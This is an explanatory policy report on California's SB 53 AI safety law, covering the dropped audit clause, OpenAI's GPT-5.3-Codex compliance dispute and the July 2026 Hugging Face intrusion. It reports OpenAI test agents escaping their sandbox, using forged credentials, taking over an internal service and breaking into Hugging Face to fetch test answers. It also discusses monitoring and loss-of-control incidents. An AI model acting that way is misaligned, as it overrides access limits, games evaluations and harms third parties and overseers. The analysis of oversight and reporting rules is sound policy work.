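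The trade associations' opposition probably contributed to the removal of the audit requirement. CalChamber had specifically objected to the audits, and the committee said officially that the changes addressed opponents' concerns. Whose pressure was decisive is much less clear. Billen's account of negotiations with the governor's office concerned the final round of amendments, which legislators adopted on the Assembly floor in early September, and the audit requirement had probably been removed the week before. The administration may well have wanted it removed too, but that is a guess.

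Money also entered California politics that August through two new political funds, one launched by Meta and the other by a group whose backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Transformer describes the funds' aim as discouraging AI regulation but reports no connection between either fund and the audit clause.

After the concession, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for the improvements but still opposed the bill unless he made further changes. In their September letter, they objected to the bill's focus on large companies, the quarterly summaries for the emergency office and a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error.

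### Were there too few auditors?

The argument that the audit market was immature combines three complaints: few people could do audits, auditors had no agreed standards, and developers restricted their access. The July clause addressed some of these problems better than others.

A shortage of auditors was probably the easiest problem to fix, because the law would have covered so few companies. Transformer names Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of developers above the $500 million threshold. Even with a threshold of $100 million, probably only a few companies would have had a large enough model. Four years seems long enough to train teams for perhaps a dozen audits a year.

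But an audit firm would have to hire expensive specialists to serve a handful of possible clients, and losing one client could ruin the firm, which would worsen the usual conflict of interest. The committee replied that a mandate with a date creates a market. This is plausible, but the committee gave no example of a mandate that had done so in another industry, and a market can exist without producing auditors who are independent of the companies they check.

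Auditors would also need standards, which a deadline does not create. CalChamber raised this problem with another California bill, AB 1405, which would set up a register of AI auditors. According to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings, CalChamber's witness called the register "premature" and warned that without clear standards it would "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, countered that businesses could not work without audited financial statements. But financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to apply, which limits the comparison.

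The SB 53 audit's narrow scope made it less useful for reducing risk but more practical. The auditor would not have needed a scientific standard for how dangerous a model is, because the company's own framework would have served as the standard. If the framework promised a test before every release, the auditor could have looked for the test in the records. This is fairly ordinary compliance work, although the auditor would have needed technical help to tell whether the company had run the test properly.

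The clause addressed the complaint about access most directly, since developers would have been legally required to provide what the auditor needed. Voluntary evaluators had no such right.

CalChamber made a different argument at the July hearing, that developers understand their models best. Delaying the audits could not have answered this objection, because if it is always true, outside auditors will still be at a disadvantage in 2030. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur whose company built the program that became Google Docs, gave a partial answer at the same hearing. He said he had never seen a technology that its builders understood less well. He and Daylami could both be right, since developers may know more than anyone else and still not know enough. An auditor can also notice that a promised test never took place without understanding the model better than its developer does.

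The shortage of auditors was therefore a good reason to delay the requirement, but it did little to justify deleting it. If the shortage had been the main worry, legislators could have chosen a later date or tied the start to the publication of standards. Their decision to remove the clause altogether suggests that opponents disliked compulsory audits themselves, or that supporters did not want to risk another veto over a duty that was more than four years away.

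The clause would not have required any audits before 2030. If the committee was right about how markets form, though, removing it had an immediate effect, because anyone deciding in 2026 whether to start an AI audit firm could no longer count on clients whom California law would require to buy audits.

### Enforcement without audits

Under the September version, only the attorney general could seek penalties, but violations would be difficult to detect. The attorney general could sue a large developer that failed to publish or send a required document, failed to report an incident, made a prohibited false statement or broke its own framework.

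Anyone can see whether a company has posted a framework on its website, but it is much harder to know whether the company is following it. The state would receive incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal deployment, but the company would write both. Members of the public could also send in reports, but the emergency office did not have to review them. Transformer judged the bill more "trust" than "verify" because catching a company would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

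Bauer-Kahan also hoped that insiders would speak up. She told the September hearing that bad actors would not identify themselves, but that people inside these companies who wanted to keep the public safe could now come forward.

The same amendments narrowed the bill's whistleblower protections. In July the bill protected employees in general, along with contractors, unpaid advisers and board members who worked on catastrophic risk. It also banned contracts that would stop outside firms from reporting concerns about such risks to the attorney general. By 5 September the new protections covered only employees whose job involved assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The committee acknowledged that these did not cover outside auditors or red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Even an auditor hired voluntarily by a company would have had no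 protection under the bill for reporting what the audit found.

A company might promise to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before its staff use it, then skip the test for one in-house model because a deadline is close. An auditor with access to the test records would have had a good chance of noticing within a year. Under the September version, no public report would cover the model, and the company could leave the missing test out of its summary to the state. A few members of the safety team would be the most likely to know. The bill gave them legal protection and an anonymous channel inside the company, but one of them would still have to decide to report their employer.

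## SB 53 as enacted, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Within six weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards the company had promised in its safety framework.

### What developers have to publish

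The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has two tiers of duties. The basic tier covers every frontier developer, including one that has only begun to train a frontier model. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the computing threshold for a frontier model. The full duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small laboratory qualifies if its parent company's revenue exceeded that amount.

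A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover:

- the use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased model weights
- the response to critical safety incidents
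- internal governance
- risks from in-house use, including models that get around oversight
- national and international standards
- when and why the company updates the framework

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report only has to give the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took to follow their framework. A system card can serve as the report.

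Under the voluntary system, Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. The deadline now makes such a delay unlawful for models above the computing threshold. Calling a model "experimental" would probably not avoid the deadline, because the law counts making a model available to outsiders for use as deployment. The law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a company can still let outsiders test a model before publishing anything.

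Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

### What goes only to the state

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models in-house. Summaries are due every three months unless the company chooses another reasonable schedule. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. The reporting duty covers only assessments the company has made, and whether it has to make one depends on what it promised in its framework.

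All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. As in the September version of the bill, unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts.

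SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes unsupervised, or escaping control, all of which the Assembly's privacy committee had singled out. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information available elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

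If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police, within 24 hours. This rule provides early warning only in limited cases because, except for deception by a model, an event doesn't count as an incident until some harm to people or property has occurred.

### Employees and false statements

The safety staff the law protects can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

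Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Officers and directors see the reports each quarter, except any officer or director accused in one.

In court, the employee must show only that whistleblowing more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, so a programmer outside the safety team who reports a violation still has some protection.

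SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption covers only statements, so the text does not protect a company that fails to follow its framework because it sincerely misread it.

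### A standard that each company writes for itself

Under SB 53, each large developer chooses its own safety thresholds and protections, and the state can penalise it for failing to follow them. The law does not specify a test that a model must pass, a level of risk that is too high, or a situation in which a company must hold a model back. The Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

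A company can also change its promises. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, so a developer that finds a safeguard too expensive can drop it as long as it does so openly. This is still an improvement on a purely voluntary policy, which a company could ignore without telling anyone.

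The maximum penalty remained $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers have reporting duties too.

The maximum penalty is small relative to Anthropic's revenue. The company reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, which means it took in the amount of the maximum penalty roughly every eight minutes. A developer only just above the $500 million threshold would need about 17 and a half hours. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, but the law does not specify how to count violations, for instance whether each day of a continuing breach is a separate one.

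A fine of this size is unlikely to delay a profitable release. The prospect of a court finding that a company broke a safety law may be a stronger deterrent, especially for a company that sells to governments and large businesses. But a court can make that finding only if someone detects the violation and the Attorney General brings a case.

### What OpenAI's framework required

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long computing tasks, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company launched while treating it as "High" capability in cybersecurity. The model passed the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking benchmarks. On one of them, a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI was not certain that the model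 deserved the High rating, but applied it as a precaution because it could not rule out that level of capability.

The rating matters because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) links each level of capability to risks and safeguards. Its entry for High cybersecurity capability has three relevant columns, summarised here.

| Capability | Associated risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | More numerous and larger cyberattacks. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that can bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks | Strong security; protection against misuse for external deployment; protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |

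A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Long-range autonomy is the ability to complete a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from other computers.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had triggered the High threshold without the required misalignment safeguards in place. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that SB 53 had made OpenAI's promises to implement these safeguards legally binding.

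OpenAI had anticipated the objection in its system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It explained that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

Encode's Nathan Calvin replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI was calling its criteria unclear to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project added that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them first.

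### Which reading fits the text

The critics have the better reading of this entry. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the description of a risk, while the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment without mentioning autonomy. OpenAI limited that requirement to large-scale internal deployment, so it could easily have added a condition about autonomy.

OpenAI's reading does have some basis, though. The column's title describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", and under the framework, staff are supposed to choose safeguards by working out how each risk could come about. If only a highly autonomous model can create the risk, it makes some sense to reserve the safeguard for such models. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the grounds for considering a misaligned model safe.

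But that last point also works against OpenAI. If the company claims that a model lacks autonomy, under the framework it has to defend that claim in a safeguards report, with evidence of how well its protections work and an estimate of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI would avoid this process if it could skip the requirement because a model lacks autonomy.

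Another passage makes OpenAI's position harder to defend. A separate table covers risks that need more research, and the response it lists for long-range autonomy is to require a misalignment safeguards report for any model with High capability in any tracked category. GPT-5.3-Codex met that condition in two categories, since OpenAI was also treating it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI could reply that the table lists only "potential" responses, or that the passage applies only to models that already have long-range autonomy. Neither reply is very convincing, because the passage uses the word "require" and sets no such condition.

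OpenAI came close to conceding that it could not have met the stricter reading. It had been monitoring in-house use of its models for five months, but the system checked the models' activity afterwards instead of blocking it. The company wrote in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment, but argued that it gave some evidence that the model was unlikely to act against its developer's wishes.

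### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, the company had to be able to tell whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. Its spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations", and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability.

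The public evidence was mixed. OpenAI named only one proxy, Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), gives scores of 77.3% for the new model and 64% for its predecessor. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI said the network attack results suggested better long-horizon autonomy.

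However, the model solved none of the realistic, multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. It also failed two of the hardest simulations in OpenAI's own set, which required it to evade detection software or forge a trusted certificate. Together, these results suggest that the model could work alone for a long time but was not yet reliable at complicated attacks. Without a threshold, nobody could tell whether the model was autonomous enough to require the safeguards.

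Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should have applied the same caution to autonomy as to cybersecurity, where it treated the model as High because it could not rule that rating out. The argument is strong on safety grounds but weaker on legal ones, because the framework did not define a High level for long-range autonomy and made no general promise to assume the worst about it. Still, OpenAI had pledged ten months earlier to work on measuring capabilities like this one, and it then cited the lack of a measurement to explain why a safeguard did not apply.

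OpenAI's wording also shows how SB 53 can give companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI broke the law, but worries that SB 53 punishes it for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. A company whose framework left out misalignment safeguards for in-house use would have had less to violate. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires companies to choose a plan, be honest about it, and change it openly if necessary. Both have a point, because companies can easily comply by promising little. A broken promise is therefore a poor guide to which company is the most dangerous.

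### What outsiders could not establish

Anyone could compare the framework with the system card, which was enough to start the dispute, but settling it would require information that only OpenAI had.

The framework requires misalignment safeguards only when internal deployment is large, but OpenAI's explanation of its internal deployment did not include the number of users, the amount of work the model did, or the permissions it had. The company's statements suggest extensive use. OpenAI's developers announced that the Codex team had used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results, and the company said it monitored all in-house use of Codex through its standard tools.

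Outsiders also could not examine the judgement that the model lacked long-range autonomy. They had a few public benchmark scores, but not the reasoning of the Safety Advisory Group or the "internal expert judgments" behind OpenAI's statement. They could not tell whether the company had other internal protections, such as tight limits on what the model could access, that might have met the framework's standard even without adequate monitoring.

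The history of the wording was equally hard to check. Drafts and emails from early 2025 might show what OpenAI meant, and records from January 2026 might show whether staff noticed the supposed ambiguity before or after they decided to release the model. If they noticed it only when the safeguards turned out not to be ready, OpenAI's explanation would look much less sincere. This could matter in court, because OpenAI's public statements about its compliance are exempt from penalties only if they were sincere and reasonable.

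An auditor with access to these records could have answered most of these questions. The audit clause that legislators removed in 2025 would also have required the auditor to point out unclear passages, though not before 2030.

### Enforcement so far

When Fortune asked about the allegation in February, a representative of the California Attorney General said the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026, no case over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public. This is weak evidence that the release was lawful, since the office could have investigated privately or decided that a penalty of about $1 million did not justify a case over ambiguous wording.

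Attorney General Rob Bonta did act against OpenAI over another matter, its AI agents' July 2026 intrusion into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. His office added in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

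California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The allegations still resemble violations of SB 53's duties, as Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and of misleading the public about its safeguards. The state may have chosen the older laws because it is seeking an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change its practices, whereas SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for fines.

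The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation and responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not yet replied to a request for comment. The allegations are untested, but if they are accurate, even an official with subpoena power has struggled to get the kind of records that would settle the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

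Meanwhile, in August 2026, OpenAI asked California to tighten SB 53 with new rules, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the request came so late that it was unclear whether legislators could act on it before their session ended. New rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors, which may have been part of their appeal.

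### The state reports due from January 2027

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year to the Legislature and the governor on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must send the Legislature a similar annual report on whistleblower disclosures. Both reports must contain only anonymised, combined information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because there are so few large developers, officials may have to keep the descriptions very general so that readers cannot guess which company was involved.

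By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company meets the definition. The Legislature would then have to amend the law to adopt any update.

SB 53 does not require any of these reports to cover the confidential summaries on in-house models or to assess whether companies followed their frameworks. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would probably appear in them only if an employee had taken it to the Attorney General, and even then the reports would not name OpenAI.

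## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the limits of incident reporting

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in-house broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The duty to report critical safety incidents under California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but according to press accounts, it did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the attack.

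### The attack and how it became public

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave hacking tasks to agents, copies of a model that work through a problem on their own, and switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking computer systems. It relied on an isolated test environment to contain the agents, but that environment failed. As OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and went to get them.

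In its later technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a research model that it never intended to release and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running with reduced safeguards. The agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's commitments to its charitable mission, reports that roughly 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

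Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know whose model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, after an alert, OpenAI's staff discovered agents misbehaving inside OpenAI's own network. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same incident.

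In its first statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity. The California Attorney General's Office later wrote that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The technical report partly supports both accounts. The alert came from OpenAI's own monitoring, but it came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and was about something else.

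Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own within days. According to Not For Private Gain, the two companies' models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after staff accidentally left the models in an environment that was not isolated. The group considers OpenAI's case the most serious of the three. Nobody outside the industry knows how many similar cases there have been, because developers that have reported nothing may have had no incidents or may have chosen not to disclose them.

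### Analysis: did SB 53 require a report?

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why OpenAI had no duty to report: the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. No court or state agency has published a ruling on the question, so the analysis below applies the law's wording to the published facts.

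**Model weights.** Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. This category does not apply because nobody is known to have been hurt, and there is no public evidence that the agents took or altered such weights.

**Catastrophic risk.** The agents' conduct fits the definition well, because they carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and escaped their developer's control, but the damage was too small. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, but nothing suggests that this cost anywhere near $1 billion. The state could argue that even modest harm counts as a catastrophic risk materialising on a small scale. That reading would make the injury limits in the other categories almost pointless, and a court would probably reject it.

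OpenAI lost control of its models, but the "loss of control" category also requires death or bodily injury, so it does not apply either.

**Deception** is the hardest category to decide. KQED's second reason seems to rest on this category's exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception, but the exception applies to no other category and is narrower than KQED implies. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not to find out whether the models would deceive OpenAI. Some earlier misbehaviour by agents also took place in training runs, which were not evaluations.

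It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI, because breaking through a barrier is not the same as lying about it. Some agents came closer to deception by using forged credentials to act as administrators of OpenAI's systems. This category also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state could point out that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", and that a model able to break into one company unsupervised might do far more damage to another. OpenAI could answer that the agents were fixated on a narrow goal and showed no sign of seeking wider harm.

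The press accounts are therefore probably right that OpenAI could lawfully have stayed silent, but the fourth category makes this less certain than reported. A cautious company would have filed a report anyway. OpenAI may have done something similar, since a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities.

The Hugging Face attack fell outside the reporting duty mostly because of the level of harm, not because the main model was unreleased. The law's text, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires a report to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so the duty already covers models used only within the company.

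### Analysis: the July 2025 draft

The answer changes under the earlier draft. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed in July 2025 counted loss of control if it caused death, injury or "damage to rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. Hugging Face's rebuilt machines and copied code would almost certainly have qualified as such damage. The case for deception would also have been stronger, because the draft did not require an increase in catastrophic risk. The other two categories would not have changed the answer. Access to weights did not have to cause injury to count under the draft, but there is still no sign that the agents obtained any weights, and the catastrophic risk category already had its billion-dollar threshold.

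The July version would also have required a company to report the first time a model reached one of the danger thresholds the company had set. In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra, a model then in development, had reached OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking. Under the July version, OpenAI would have had to report this without waiting for Astra to harm anyone.

However, the state would not have learned of the attack itself any sooner under the draft. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after the company had disclosed it publicly. The draft would still have helped, because disclosure would no longer have depended on OpenAI's willingness or on a victim noticing the attack and publishing first.

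### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for laws that force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI made its own proposal 18 days later. According to The Next Web, OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, with developers monitoring them for potentially serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

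The word "could" would let an incident count before anyone had suffered harm. But the definition concerns other organisations' security, so agents that took over only OpenAI's own systems might fall outside it. The proposal also centred on monitoring, which a company can do diligently without telling anyone what it finds. Delangue went further by demanding disclosure.

Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff and technology could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had made a similar point a year earlier while arguing for fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." It now said that its new safeguards had caused great cost and delay to its research.

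The objection has some force, but its strength depends heavily on who would have to comply. If the new duties applied only to companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, start-ups would be exempt and the companies covered could probably afford to comply. If they applied to every frontier developer, a small laboratory might have to build the same monitoring as OpenAI with far fewer staff. Kimura himself accepted that the rules could both help OpenAI and be necessary.

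Encode's Nathan Calvin found OpenAI's account of its past support for the law "a little funny", since the company had not backed the bill until after Newsom signed it. He still welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is often new to policymakers, and that it helps to hear this from OpenAI.

The request came in the final days of the legislative session. Neither Newsom's office nor Wiener responded to Politico's questions about it, and legislators do not appear to have adopted it before the session ended. OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models during training if the amendments failed.

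### The attorneys general respond

State attorneys general could act without an incident report, but they had to rely on public information. In a letter to OpenAI on 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states based their account of the attack on "public reporting" and the companies' own posts. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, including those of any earlier intrusions, and to protect staff who reported wrongdoing. They also said that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection, data-privacy and other laws.

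They also asked OpenAI to stop evaluations that prompt models to carry out complex attacks until it showed that it could run them safely. The request was understandable, but companies use such tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, and a long halt would leave both OpenAI and the public knowing less about the next dangerous model.

Three weeks later, one of the signatories, the Alabama Attorney General, announced a subpoena to determine whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

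California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had more leverage than most because he had negotiated with OpenAI before. In 2025 he allowed the company to restructure in return for binding commitments, including safety oversight by a committee of its nonprofit's board. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item relaying Politico's reporting, lists the areas of law he said he was watching across the industry: consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights.

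Bonta's lawsuit of 16 November alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition claim fits the allegation that OpenAI falsely assured people it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. The public nuisance claim fits the allegation that the tests endangered anyone with an internet-connected computer. Neither claim requires the state to prove that anyone died or was injured, so both are easier to apply to this attack than SB 53's incident categories.

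SB 53 also lets the state penalise a company for breaking its own safety framework, but this power may also have been limited. In May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and says it largely applies to models deployed externally. If so, a failure to contain a model during in-house testing might not break any commitment enforceable under SB 53.

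According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to state Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No reporting duty had revealed this number before his investigation. The complaint's opening account does not cover how serious these cases were, and some may have been trivial.

US Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs of the incidents and called its 31 August reply "insufficient" because it did not include them. OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, enough access to study the agents' behaviour, and METR published its findings on 26 August. This outside review was useful, but OpenAI had chosen who could conduct it.

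### Harm or warning signs

The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says incident reporting is meant to let governments intervene before an incident escalates into a catastrophe. A definition that requires death or injury serves this purpose badly, especially for hacking, which can do a lot of damage without physically hurting anyone. In OpenAI's case, there were signs of trouble for about six weeks before the attack.

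For each sign, the table shows the date given in OpenAI's technical report and the date a report would have been due if SB 53's 15-day deadline had applied.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Around 10 June |
| 27 June | Agents were probing the research network; on-call staff advised that the test could continue | 12 July |
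| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | 20 July |
| 20 July | Agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 4 August |

Only the first report would have reached the state before the attack began on 11 July. The second would have been due during the attack, and the third a week after it ended. A broader definition would therefore have needed a much shorter deadline. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken over the internal service. Even with a 72-hour deadline like the one in SB 1047, the report could have arrived slightly too late for the state to stop the restart, though still in time for it to question the restart before the attack.

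The state may well not have understood a report in June either, since OpenAI's own incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. A reporting requirement would more likely have helped inside the company. If staff must decide whether an event is reportable, somebody senior has to look at it, so the on-call team could not have settled the matter alone on 27 June. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

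The case against reporting warning signs is that there are so many of them. If OpenAI had to report every one of its 80 or more losses of control, and other developers did the same, a small state office could easily miss the one that mattered. Companies might also look less hard for problems they would have to report. A threshold of death or injury is at least clear to everyone.

Excluding tests is not a good way to reduce the number of reports. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill's reportable events include losses of control and models that hide their actions from monitoring, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's reporting rule would therefore probably have missed the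 Hugging Face attack, because the agents were taking a test.

A more workable trigger might be a model gaining access to a system that its developer did not authorise it to enter. Companies that suffer a data breach in California already have to disclose it, as KQED points out, and they cannot wait to see whether a thief uses the data. A similar rule for AI agents would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and, judging by the published descriptions, the Anthropic and Meta cases. If the rule included the developer's own systems, which OpenAI's proposed definition might not, it would also have covered the takeover that OpenAI's staff found on 5 July.

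## Reporting and audit rules in New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois took most of their frontier AI laws from California's SB 53, often word for word, including its narrow definition of a critical safety incident. They differ mainly on outside audits. New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement before passing their bill, while Illinois became the first state to require audits. The European Union relies more on a regulator, the AI Office, which receives full reports that the public does not see.

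### New York's missing audit requirement

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version New York had passed by July 2025 did not require audits, as the California Chamber of Commerce correctly argued that month in a dispute with California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The committee seems to have relied on an early version of the bill. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as introduced in March 2025, defined what a developer could redact from its safety framework "or audit report", so the bill presumably required audits. In the version the legislature passed on 12 June, the same definition mentions only the framework. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, a log of the bill's progress, shows amendments on 3 and 9 June, so legislators had removed the audit requirement about five weeks before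 the California hearing. They also removed a section on employees' rights in the same period, and the final act has no whistleblower section.

In other ways the bill that passed in June was much tougher than SB 53. *California’s SB 53*, a comparison of the two by the policy research group Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the New York bill would have banned releasing any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill covered companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

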